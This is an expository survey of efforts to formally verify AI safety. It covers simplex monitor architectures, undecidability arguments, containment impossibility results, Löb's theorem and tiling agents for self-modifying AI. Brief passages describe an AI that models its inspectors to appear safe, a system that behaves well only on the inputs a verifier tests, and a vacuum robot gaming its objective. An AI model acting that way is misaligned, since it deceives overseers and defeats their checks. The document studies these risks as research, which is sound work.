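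Machine checking makes that sort of error much less likely, but it can't supply a missing assumption about what attackers will do. Muehlhauser expected the corresponding problem to be worse for AI, because specifying friendliness involves a lot of philosophy.

Muehlhauser still thought proofs gave more precision than any other method. He quoted a 2005 message in which Yudkowsky pointed out that, if a formal system is consistent, a proof with ten thousand steps is as reliable as one with ten, but if a machine has ten thousand independent parts, each with a 99.99 per cent chance of working, the chance that they all work is only 37 per cent. Muehlhauser concluded that a friendly AI might work if its builders proved it correct, and definitely wouldn't work if they didn't. His examples support the claim that a proven AI might work, but he gave no argument that an AI backed by weaker evidence must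 always fail.

Kathleen Fisher managed a programme on secure vehicle software at DARPA, the US military's research agency. When MIRI asked her how anyone could verify a system that keeps learning, she described a simplex architecture. In this design, a monitor watches the intelligent system and, if that system seems about to leave a defined range of safe behaviour, switches control to a much simpler one. Engineers verify the monitor, the simple system and the switching code, but not the intelligent system. She thought this was feasible with the technology of the time. Klein also recommended it, and suggested that the simple system in a drone could fly home or land in a free spot.

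The arrangement suits aircraft because engineers can describe safe flight with measurements such as height and speed, and there is usually somewhere to land. It is harder to apply to an AI that gives advice or designs other systems, because a simple monitor may not be able to tell harmful advice from good advice.

Klein doubted that anyone could go much further. He said that a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour cannot, by definition, be verified as safe, because nobody knows what it will do. That claim is too strong if safety means staying within a limit, since a proof that S1 stays within its limits holds however surprising its results are. Klein's argument applies much better to systems whose safety depends on the consequences of their actions.

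Both Klein and Kathleen Fisher said that code is much easier to verify if its programmers planned for verification from the start. Otherwise, Fisher explained, many of the necessary invariants exist only in the programmers' heads and can take a very long time to rediscover. She also said that research on new capabilities is usually ahead of research on making them secure, partly because security brings in no money of its own. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant guessed that the fastest route to general AI was a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms. If so, the first such system would probably be one of the hardest to verify.

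*Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, a 2014 MIRI article, pointed out that a general AI, unlike a kernel or compiler, can model the people who inspect it, so it may choose actions because they make it look safe. The article therefore recommended research into what people should require of such an AI, as well as better tools for verifying that it meets those requirements. MIRI concentrated on the requirements, partly because far fewer researchers worked on them. To show that early work can pay off, the article mentioned covert channels, which are hidden ways of passing information between programs. Researchers had studied them successfully for decades before anyone saw them used in practice.

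### Four ways an AI system can fail

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, separated these problems more clearly. Their article was the basis of an open letter with nearly 7,000 signatures. They divided the work of making AI robust into four areas:

- **Verification** asks whether the system meets its formal requirements.
- **Validity** asks whether a system that meets them might still behave in unwanted ways.
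- **Security** deals with deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- **Control** deals with how people can correct a system that is already running.

A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements". Such a theorem can be correct but unhelpful if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to collect as much dirt as possible can repeatedly empty its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt. The requirement should have been to keep the floor clean. Russell and colleagues pointed out that nobody can verify the requirements themselves.

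They suggested verifying that a system in a poorly known environment acts correctly given the information it has, as Fisher, Dennis and Webster did. They also hoped that people could verify an AI's components separately and combine the results, but noted that researchers had no mathematical framework for comparing the possible designs.

Learning makes verification harder, because the behaviour depends on data that the designers haven't seen. Statistical learning theory can still provide guarantees of a weaker kind. In the simplest textbook case, a learner chooses from *N* possible programs and finds one that fits all its examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, that program will be wrong in no more than a fraction ε of new cases, provided that

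```
number of examples ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε
```

A learner that can choose any 1,000-bit program needs about 707 million examples if ε and δ are both one in a million. For one-megabyte programs, it needs about 5.5 trillion. Narrowing the class of programs therefore reduces the number of examples needed, which is another argument for small learners like Drexler's. But the guarantee applies only if new cases come from the same source as the examples, and this condition fails when a robot enters an unfamiliar building. Russell and colleagues judged that such guarantees mostly covered unrealistic settings and even there required prohibitively many examples.

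Researchers wanted methods that would give high confidence that a learning agent would come to meet its design criteria in realistic conditions. One starting point was the partial program, in which the designer fixes some constraints on behaviour and the agent learns the rest. A few researchers had also tried to verify neural networks. Proving that the software carries out the intended learning algorithm would be a separate task, an ordinary verification problem of the kind that seL4 and CompCert had shown to be manageable.

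Their long-term priorities also included systems that modify themselves, perhaps many times in succession. The seL4 project gives some idea of how much work it takes to keep a proof up to date when people make the changes. Small local improvements needed little new proof, and when the team added a simple system call in a day, updating the proof took less than a week. But a change to the way programs reply to messages, which affected less than 5 per cent of the code, broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year.

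## The dispute over undecidability, from 2010 on

By 2009 people had proved important properties of a real kernel and compiler, although Rice's theorem rules out any algorithm that decides such properties for all programs. Around 2010 Mark Waser, an AI researcher, used the theorem against Yudkowsky's plan to prove that an AI is friendly. Friendliness is a property of what a program does, and some programs would have it while others wouldn't, so the theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is friendly. Waser took this to mean that nobody could prove an AI safe.

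The usual reply is that a designer needs a proof for only one AI, not a way to test all programs, and can choose a design that makes the proof possible. Rice's theorem implies that any checker that always gives an answer is wrong about at least one program. It doesn't imply that the checker is wrong about most programs, or about any program that somebody would want to run. Which program the checker gets wrong also depends on the checker, and a different one may handle that program correctly.

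### Two programs that add

If Waser's argument worked, it would also rule out calculators, because "adds two numbers" is a non-trivial property of what a program computes.

```
plain_add(a, b):
    return a + b

strange_add(a, b):
    run machine T for a steps
    if T has stopped, return a + b − 1
    otherwise, return a + b
```

T is a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can be set up to carry out any computation. If T halts at step 1,000, strange_add correctly returns 1,000 for 999 + 1, but it also returns 1,000 for 1,000 + 1. No test with *a* below 1,000 would reveal the error. If T never halts, strange_add always adds correctly. Deciding whether strange_add is correct therefore requires deciding whether T halts, which no algorithm can do for every T. Someone who needs an adder can avoid the problem by using plain_add.

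Programmers don't normally write software whose correctness depends on an arbitrary Turing machine, so they rarely encounter this difficulty by accident. Every program in a total language halts, but whether such a program adds correctly is still undecidable. For example, strange_add always finishes, since it runs T for only *a* steps, and a programmer could write it in Meyer and Ritchie's Loop language.

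The reply to Waser shows that his conclusion doesn't follow from Rice's theorem, but not that a provably safe AI exists. Addition has a one-line specification and a one-line program, and nobody knows whether a program intelligent enough to be useful can be anything like plain_add.

Some programmers draw a more modest lesson from the theorem. If no method can verify an arbitrary program once it is written, people should develop a program together with the reasons it is correct. Klein and Kathleen Fisher also recommended this, because it had saved so much work in practice. But the theorem alone doesn't make later verification hopeless. A verifier that may answer "don't know" never has to be wrong, and it might give that answer mostly for contrived programs like strange_add. Even a program found by automatic search isn't arbitrary. A neural network, for example, has a regular structure that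 a verifier can use, although checking large networks has proved very hard.

### Restricted languages or a proof with every program

Commenters on *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a forum post about the many easy discoveries still to be made in MIRI's areas of research, debated how often undecidability causes trouble in practice. One said that people routinely prove facts about programs, even though this is supposed to be undecidable, because the problem hardly ever comes up. A specialist in the semantics of programming languages (the mathematical study of what programs mean) strongly disagreed. In his experience, people in the field run into Rice's theorem all the time. They get around it by building algorithms, and even entire languages, in which undecidability cannot arise, so they analyse only a subset of all programs.

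He sorted programs into four kinds. Some are meant to finish, and programmers can write them in a language that guarantees they will. Others, such as operating systems, are meant to run forever, and a language can guarantee that they keep producing output, as Turner had proposed. A few depend on whether some other program halts, as strange_add does. For those, researchers can often prove that the problem is undecidable and then set a firm limit on the number of steps. The rest are muddled, and people mostly write them by mistake.

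Other programmers saw little need for a restricted language if every program comes with a proof. In C, for instance, a program can write to any memory address, which causes many bugs and security holes. But someone who is already proving that a C program does its job can also prove that each write goes to a permitted address, and tools could handle nearly all of the extra bookkeeping automatically. On this view, the choice of language makes little difference to the total work for a large program, because most of the proof concerns that program's specific purpose. Similarly, it is enough to prove that an AI won't do something harmful, even if its language would allow it.

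The seL4 project partly supports this view, because its programmers proved that a kernel written in C was correct. But they avoided several features of C, and they had to prove facts about pointers that many safer languages guarantee.

The two approaches are similar because programs with an accepted proof also form a limited class, and a proof checker can recognise its members. A restricted language saves programmers from writing some proofs but excludes some programs they could have proved correct.

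### Running other programs in a total language

An AI that designs its own successors would probably want to write programs and try them out. However, a total language cannot express its own interpreter. If it could, it could also express a program that runs program *n* on input *n* and adds 1, and that program's output on its own number would have to equal itself plus 1.

That argument assumes that a program's code is a plain number or text, so a program can receive its own code as an ordinary input. In 2016 the computer scientists Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg got around the argument with typed representations, in which a program's code carries its type. They wrote an interpreter for System F-omega, a small total language, in System F-omega itself. Given the code of a program that turns numbers into numbers, the interpreter recovers that program. But the code isn't a number, so the type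 rules don't allow the step "run program *n* on input *n*", and the contradiction can't arise.

This exception doesn't help much if an AI writes its successors as ordinary text, because the AI would first have to convert the text into typed code. If the language contained a converter that worked for every such program, combining it with the interpreter would bring back the contradiction.

A time limit is more useful. A total language can express "run this program for at most a trillion steps", because that always finishes, even when the program comes from a Turing-complete language. An AI written in a total language could therefore run any program for as long as its operators would realistically wait. It could not calculate a long enough limit for every program in its own language, because it would then have a complete interpreter for that language after all. This is a small loss in practice,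 since the operators would not wait indefinitely for a result.

### Decidable questions that take too long

Some people argue that Rice's theorem has no bearing on real software because every real computer has a finite memory. They have a point. A program with a fixed amount of memory and no new input can be in only so many states. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. Anyone can therefore decide whether it halts by running it until it stops or repeats a state.

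A question is "decidable" if some algorithm always gives the right answer, however long it takes. A program with just 100 bits of memory has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible states. A processor that performs three billion steps a second could need 13 trillion years to go through them, nearly a thousand times the age of the universe.

A proof often makes it unnecessary to check every state a program can reach. The imagined theorem prover S1 has far too many states to list, but there is a short proof that it stays within its memory limit, because it checks every address before it writes. A designer who wants a quick proof of a property therefore has to build in a simple reason for it to hold, and limiting the program's memory or running time isn't enough.

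### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied undecidability to confinement. They imagined a controller that blocks a program if running it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. The controller must first decide whether a program R, given the state of the world D as its input, will do harm. They proved that no algorithm can decide this in every case, using a program they called HaltHarm:

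```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run machine T on input I
    harm humans
```

Running T harms nobody, because T has no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T halts on I, and otherwise never reaches its second line. A perfect test for harm would reveal whether T halts on I, for every T and I, which is impossible.

For example, let T be the halving-and-tripling loop. Proving that HaltHarm does harm for every starting number would require proving that the loop always reaches 1, which no one has done. A sensible operator would refuse to run this program until the question was settled. The controller in the theorem can't refuse on those grounds, because it has to allow every program that is in fact harmless. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious controller that blocks whatever it can't prove harmless.

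The proof concerns all programs, so to apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence must be able to simulate every Turing machine, that its possible inputs include everything such a machine could receive, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms people. They concluded that containing such a system is incomputable.

An AI can satisfy the first part of this assumption and still be predictable in the way that matters. The proof itself relies on T being harmless while it runs in isolation. An AI could likewise run any program it chose in a sealed area of memory, and act on a result only if a proof checker accepted it. Proving that it acts only on accepted results would not require predicting what any of those programs will do.

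The researchers considered and rejected limited program classes. They wrote that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those used for train scheduling, and that such restrictions "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence". In their view, a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change has to be written in a Turing-complete language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input.

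Their example of train scheduling understated what formal methods had achieved, since seL4 and CompCert had both been finished years earlier. They also gave no reason why work on epidemics requires a Turing-complete language, and any calculation that ends within a known time can be done without one. Their argument about sensors and the state of the world was stronger. Specifying what a system that acts on the whole world must not do is very hard, but that difficulty would remain even if halting were decidable.

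They also compared an AI with busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts, having written the most symbols possible for a halting machine with its number of states. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers in general. The best five-state machine known wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but nobody knew whether about 40 other five-state machines would ever halt. The researchers reasoned that if such small machines are so hard to analyse, a superintelligence must be harder still. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state machine, with a proof checked in Coq. So people can sometimes settle every case of a certain size even when the general problem is undecidable. They may never settle all the six-state machines, but a designer doesn't need to build an AI out of the machines that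 are hardest to analyse.

The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), has the same proof and the same assumption. It adds that some programs can be predicted to halt, and that undecidability only means not all of them can. It also adds the practical conclusion that, even in the best case, people will have to accept some small rate of error when judging whether a machine is harmful. This conclusion holds only for a test that must answer yes or no about every machine.

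The article attracted a lot of press coverage, much of which presented it as proof that safe AI is impossible. In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which accepts the mathematics but rejects that conclusion. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, anyone can predict what a program will do if all it does is print "I am not dangerous" and stop. Writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

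CSER also disputed the assumption that a superintelligence might run any program at all, arguing that engineers could build it not to. It added that the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary, and that an intelligent system would choose routines likely to finish and to help. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Alan Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replied that such a person could carry out any program, but actually carries out particular ones for particular reasons.

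This reply answers the claim of impossibility, but an AI that only tends to choose sensible routines gives weaker assurance than one that provably cannot run any other kind. The Cambridge researchers themselves warned that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice, which they called a great potential source of risk.

### Safe, trusted and general

A later result starts from a system that may say "don't know", so the point about cautious checkers doesn't dispose of it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. Rina Panigrahy works at Google Research and Vatsal Sharan at the University of Southern California. Their result depends on these definitions:

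- A system is **safe** if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
- A system is **trusted** if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an **AGI** if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. Suppose a system A examines programs and answers "always halts", "does not always halt" or "don't know". In the simplest case A itself always finishes, and a programmer writes this:

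```
contrary_program:
    if A's answer about contrary_program is "always halts":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If A answers "always halts", the program loops forever and A is wrong. If A answers "does not always halt", the program stops and A is also wrong. A safe system must therefore answer "don't know", and the program then stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can follow this reasoning and prove that the program halts. People can solve a problem that A can't, so A isn't an AGI in the sense defined above.

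Developers could train a new version of A to handle this program, but someone could then write a contrary program for the new version. A similar result holds if A gives probabilities that only have to be roughly right. Panigrahy and Sharan also considered a version with a time limit of T steps, in which the program stops at once if A answers "does not halt within T steps" and otherwise loops forever. An accurate A can't give that answer early, since the program would then stop before the limit. If T is a billion, A has to run for almost a billion steps or answer "don't know", while a person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program won't halt in that time. The question is decidable, because anyone can run the program for a billion steps and check, but A can't answer it quickly.

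A deliberately limited system avoids the conflict because it is not an AGI. When the theorem prover S1 can't find a proof, it prints "none found", which is the answer a safe system has to give here. It therefore stays safe, and people can still trust it. Omohundro never needed his first systems to match people at everything. The definition of AGI is also so demanding that a system could outperform every person in every science and still not meet it because of one contrived program about itself.

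The people in the proof have an advantage only because they assume that A is safe. A can also prove that the program halts if A is safe, but it can't simply assume its own safety and conclude that the program halts. Löb's theorem sets a related limit. Panigrahy and Sharan didn't claim that people reason better than AI in general, and they noted that looser definitions could avoid the conflict and still be useful.

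Panigrahy and Sharan renamed safety "accuracy" and AGI "human-level reasoning" in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, their version for FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing. The new names fit better, because a system that never makes a false claim could still do harm in other ways. They also extended the result from halting to any non-trivial property of what a program does, including whether it ever enters a state that people have defined as harmful. For that case they assumed that A always finishes and never enters a harmful state itself.

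If the verifier A examines only programs in a total language, nobody can write the contrary program about halting, because programs in that language cannot loop forever. But someone can still write a contrary program about harm if the language can also express A. That program runs A on its own text, does harm if A answers "harmless", and otherwise stops. Designers can prevent this by choosing a class of programs that cannot run the verifier, for example because they have less time or memory than it needs.

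### Systems that keep changing themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita of Jaume I University in Spain made the broadest claim of this kind. He defined an AGI as a Turing-complete system that can modify itself in open-ended ways, and argued that no algorithm can certify the safety of such a system, or of any verifier powerful enough to judge it. He called this the "Expressivity Invariant".

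For a fixed system, Gumbau Mezquita relied mainly on Rice's theorem. He also answered Melo and colleagues, who had argued in 2025 that the problem becomes decidable if people build AI only from machines that are guaranteed to halt. He accepted that anyone can in principle check a single finite system by going through all its states, but he compared this with solving chess, which has around 10⁴⁴ positions. He added that no algorithm can establish that a property holds in every possible finite configuration, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, and argued that a self-modifying system might turn into any of them. But a designer who limits which configurations the system can turn into doesn't need a guarantee for the others.

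He modeled each self-modification as a rule that turns one program into the next. He proved that, for certain rules and certain safety properties, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule changes its safety status. In his example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule replaces it with a program that gives the same answer for the input 0 and no answer for any other input.

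He concluded that even if people know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. His example doesn't support this. Under that rule the next version is never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The undecidable question is whether the current program is safe, and his conclusion assumes that people already know the answer.

The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers question 0, and each new version treats question 0 the way the old version treated question 1. Someone who knows only that the current version answers question 0 can't tell whether the next version will.

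Gumbau Mezquita also claimed that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. This is too strong. Suppose only the last line of a program can output anything, and that line replaces every number above 100 with 100. If the system may rewrite everything except that line, then by induction no version will ever output a number above 100, even if the system keeps changing forever. Omohundro had something similar in mind when he required that a system improve itself only in specified ways.

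Gumbau Mezquita granted that his theorem may not apply if a system can make only a small, fixed set of changes, though he thought this restriction would reduce its capacity to improve. He also discussed proof-carrying code, in which a system must supply a proof of safety before it acts. The checker can be fast, but the system must then forgo safe actions whose proofs are too long. He described a similar arrangement for a self-modifying system, which would stop after every change until people had verified it again. These are real drawbacks, but Omohundro's plan accepted them from the start, so the theorem doesn't count against it.

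He also showed that if a verifier examines a system's behaviour on a finite number of inputs at each stage, the system can behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others, and can keep doing so as it changes. This is a serious objection to relying on tests. Gumbau Mezquita extended it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that nobody can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a verifier can also read the program. The proof that the small multiplication program is correct covers every pair of whole numbers, and a checker can verify it in a few steps.

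He similarly argued that a supervisor able to judge an AGI must itself be an AGI, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. A small proof checker ends this regress if the AI supplies the proofs, because the checker only has to confirm each step and never changes. The regress is harder to end when the system that approves each new version is also one of the parts being replaced.

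## 2010–2015: Can a limited system vouch for a stronger successor?

In October 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published an essay against what he called the "Scary Idea" of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute (later MIRI). The idea was that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end humanity. Goertzel objected that proofs concern mathematical computers, whereas real computers obey physical laws that people keep revising. A proof based on current physics might therefore become irrelevant.

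A reader on LessWrong replied that Goertzel had misunderstood whose proofs Yudkowsky wanted. Yudkowsky had written of a mind that makes "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". The reader took this to mean that the AI, before changing its own code, proves to itself that the change will preserve its values. On this reading, its designers need to understand thoroughly what they are building, but they don't necessarily need a proof that it is harmless. Yudkowsky described his plan in much the same way when replying to Christiano's encrypted box.

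Yudkowsky wanted a proof about how a system chooses its actions, not about the effects of those actions on the world. Fisher, Dennis and Webster later wanted the same kind of proof. Each new version of Yudkowsky's AI would have to choose by the same criterion, so each version would have to judge whether the next one did. Omohundro's roadmap from S1 to S2 and S3 also needs something to approve each successor.

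### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had described an AI that works this way. One part of his Gödel machine interacts with the environment while another part searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code, its information about the environment, and the utility it should maximise. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after it has proved that switching to the new code now will bring more utility than continuing to search.

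For example, a machine that spends half its time on a useless routine might prove that removing the routine would increase its utility. If it never finds such a proof, it keeps running its original code. The proof shows only that the change is better under the definition of utility that people have given the machine, which may be wrong.

The new version may also rewrite itself, so the old version has to account for what those later rewrites will do. The new version will accept only rewrites it has proved useful, and people readily conclude from this that the rewrites will be useful, but a formal system can't in general infer that a statement is true from the fact that it can prove it.

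### Where the obvious argument breaks down

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. Their agents must prove that an action achieves a goal, but the difficulty is the same if they must prove that the action is safe.

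Let T be a formal theory that can express ordinary arithmetic. The system's reasoning goes like this:

1. The system takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule.
3. From the successor's code, it proves that the successor will take an action only if T proves that action safe.
4. It wants to conclude that every action the successor takes will be safe.

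To get from line 3 to line 4, the system needs the statement "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for statements P that it already proves. The system can therefore reach line 4 only for actions it has already proved safe. It would have to work out the successor's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor.

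The theorem has a short proof. Let P be any statement, and suppose T proves "if P is provable, then P". Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P".

- Suppose L is provable. T can then also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. Together with L, this gives P. So if L is provable, P is provable too, and T can carry out this reasoning itself.
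- By assumption, if P is provable, then P. It follows that if L is provable, then P. But that is just what L states, so T has now proved L.
- Since T has proved L, it can also prove that L is provable, and L then gives P.

The argument works for any P, including "0 = 1". A theory that could prove that everything it proves is true would therefore be inconsistent, so its proofs could not be relied on.

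In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver illustrated how strange the result can be with a machine that may perform some action once it has verified a certain statement. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved the statement. The machine can't act on this report. It has to ask for the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows that the check will succeed. The machine may not even be able to rely on its own reasoning, because it might have a short proof that the statement is provable when a proof of the statement itself is too long to write out.

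### Weaker and weaker theories

A system can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T1 be the theory T0 with the added assumption that everything T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same assumption about T1, and so on. A system that reasons in T3 can approve a successor that reasons in T2, which can approve one in T1, which can approve one in T0. The system that reasons in T0 can't approve any successor that acts on its own proofs in T0, even an exact copy of itself.

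Starting from T1,000,000 allows a million replacements, but the sequence of replacements still ends. Logicians can extend the series of theories beyond all the whole numbers, but every descent through it still ends after finitely many steps. The loss of proving power may not matter much in practice, because T0 could already contain all the mathematics that engineers normally use. The more serious problem is that each replacement uses up one level, even if it only makes the system run faster.

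Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the series forever while keeping every member at or above a chosen strength. Weaver called both constructions clever but nonstandard, and proposed another.

In Weaver's system, a statement is "assertible" if there is a perfect justification for it. The system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but it can't generally infer that an assertible statement is true, and this restriction keeps Löb's theorem from causing a contradiction. To make up for this, the designers add a rule that if a statement permits an action, so does the statement that it is assertible. The machine can then act on its assistant's report. Weaver also proved that if the axioms of the underlying theory are true, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

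A successor that acts independently is harder to approve, because the first system has to accept all its future judgements at once. Weaver allowed the first system to act if it can prove that success is assertibly assertible, and so on, with the word repeated *k*₁ times. Its successor needs *k*₂ repetitions, the next one *k*₃, and each number is one greater than the next:

```
k1 = k2 + 1,   k2 = k3 + 1,   k3 = k4 + 1,   ...
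```

No whole numbers satisfy this infinite list, because a countdown from any number eventually reaches zero. But any finite part of the list has a solution, and a proof can use only finitely many equations, so no proof can derive a contradiction from the list. Weaver suggested thinking of *k*₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He doubted that the problem as stated had any standard solution.

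### Probabilities and trust in a future self

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried another approach in 2013, having a system assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs. A consistent theory can't define truth for all its own sentences, because it could then form the sentence "this sentence is false". The researchers showed that a system can consistently hold beliefs about its own probabilities if it knows them to any finite precision but not exactly. For example, the system gives the sentence "this sentence has a probability below one half" a probability of exactly one half, but can never tell whether that probability is slightly below one half.

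Armstrong pointed out in the same year that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning in general. This removed an objection to self-trust, but he didn't show that any particular probabilistic agent would approve its successors.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI named the kind of trust these researchers wanted "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent should be able to trust its future self to use its intelligence to pursue the agent's goals, even though the agent can't predict exactly what that future self will do. Similarly, a chess player can't predict all of a stronger player's moves, since anyone who could would play just as well.

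Trusting too easily is also dangerous. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described the procrastination paradox, in which an agent trusts its future self without a reason and puts off a task forever. Suppose the agent must press a button once, on any day. On Monday it reasons that it will still have the same goal on Tuesday and so will press the button eventually, and it does nothing. On Tuesday it reasons the same way about Wednesday. If this continues every day, its beliefs stay consistent but it never presses the button. A deadline prevents this, because on the last day the agent can no longer leave the task to its future self.

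Demski and Garrabrant added that the results on Vingean reflection covered only limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one.

### Steinhardt and Fallenstein on whether it matters

In 2013, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student with experience in program verification, argued with Fallenstein on LessWrong about whether this work was relevant to real AI. Steinhardt thought that MIRI had not looked at concrete enough cases. He noted that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without proving that their reasoning is sound, and that programmers routinely prove facts about software.

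He suggested an AI with a routine for choosing actions and a score for how well it is doing. The AI looks for a new routine and a proof that, from some point on, the new routine will always produce a higher score. Whether an arbitrary routine will do this is probably undecidable, but the AI can pick one that is easy to analyse. It can sort all possible states of the world into finitely many groups and record which group might lead to which, including a connection whenever it is unsure. A computer can then search the resulting diagram completely. For example, if a drone's diagram has no path from "flying" or "low on fuel" to "crashed", the new routine will never crash the drone, provided the diagram includes everything that might happen.

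Steinhardt also suggested that the AI could require a proof of safety with every change. He accepted that this would exclude some safe changes that have no proof, but did not consider that a severe restriction.

Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work had started from this rule, and that the objection had nothing to do with Rice's theorem. Steinhardt believed that an AI with this rule would be safe because he trusted that a change with a proof of safety is safe. The AI would need the same belief about its successors. The first AI can't examine the design of the millionth, which will use principles that nobody has discovered yet, so it needs a general argument that each AI in the series builds only safe ones.

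The two also disagreed about how much confidence each change requires. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a simulation of his own brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping his values. Fallenstein thought ordinary human reasoning would either let a disastrous mistake through or make him stop long before the end. The arithmetic supports the concern. If a billion changes each carry an independent one-in-a-million risk, about a thousand will go wrong. For a 99 per cent chance that none goes wrong, the risk per change must be about one in 100 billion. Fallenstein knew of no way to reach that level of confidence except formal proof.

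In a related discussion, Steinhardt pointed out that a program analyser can check its own code like any other program, and that if the analyser answers "unsure" about a proposed change, the AI can try a different change. Another participant replied that such tools don't encounter the problem because they look for proofs in forms their programmers chose, and never have to establish that their own reasoning is sound. A general AI, the participant argued, would need to invent new forms of proof.

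Steinhardt asked for an example of a realistic AI that would run into Löb's theorem. Fallenstein could describe only simple logical models, because nobody knew how to write down a general AI, and they didn't settle the matter. Steinhardt had good evidence that people can verify limits they can write down, but his tools gave him no general argument about an endless series of successors. Fallenstein's case depended on guesses that an advanced AI would make a huge number of changes to itself without human review and would rely on formal proofs to do so.

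A commenter defending the research on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work, admitted that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that solving the problem would help anyone build a safe AI. The commenter still thought a precisely stated problem was valuable, because researchers can check whether their proofs work.

### Checking a successor without trusting it

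Weaver identified a much easier case, in which the successor may not act and serves only as an assistant that proves theorems. The first system can then handle its reports with the rule about assertible statements. For a machine that modifies itself, he suggested that this restriction could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

The same distinction applies to Omohundro's plan, which Weaver did not discuss. The imagined theorem prover S1 has to prove only that S2 stays within its limits. That proof doesn't depend on whether the theorems S2 later proves are true, so Löb's theorem causes no difficulty at this stage.

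A series of systems can go further if the rule for replacing them never changes. A commenter on Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* proposed that each system only needs to confirm that the next will take no action without a proof in T that the action is safe, and will build no successor without the same restrictions. This guarantees that every action has a proof, but concluding that every action is safe still requires trust in T.

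People can supply that trust from outside, and for simple limits they need to assume only that T is consistent. Suppose T proves that a program never exceeds its memory limit, but the program exceeds it at step 5,000. T could also prove that the program exceeds the limit, by calculating those 5,000 steps, and would contradict itself. So if T is consistent, every program that T proves will stay within its memory limit does so. T can't prove its own consistency, but designers can choose a theory that mathematicians have used for generations without finding a contradiction. They can then be confident about every version that a fixed checker accepts, however long the series becomes.

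| What the successor may do | What people or the earlier system must establish | Does Löb's theorem cause trouble? |
|---|---|---|
| Run inside limits that a fixed operating system enforces | That the operating system enforces them | No |
| Submit proofs to a fixed checker | That each proof is valid | No |
| Install any program that a fixed checker accepts as staying within fixed limits | That T is consistent | T can't prove this, but people can assume it |
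| Act on anything it proves about the world | That everything it will prove is true | Yes |
| Replace T with a stronger theory | That the stronger theory is reliable | Yes |

A successor may also replace the checker with a faster one if it can prove that the new checker accepts only proofs the old one would accept. It cannot justify adopting a stronger theory in the same way, because if T could prove that theory consistent, T would also prove its own consistency. The commenter on the walkthrough recognised this limitation and asked whether it was too severe, since no system in the series could ever improve its basic logic.

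The drawback seems small in Omohundro's early stages, since a theorem prover can find far better proofs without changing the rules that define a valid proof. People also have to approve each new set of limits, because S2 is supposed to have more freedom than S1. Human approval becomes harder in the later stages, because a system that defends the world against hostile AI may have to act, and perhaps redesign itself, faster than people can review its decisions. It would then need permission to act on its own conclusions about the world, and an earlier system could approve it only by trusting its reasoning in general.

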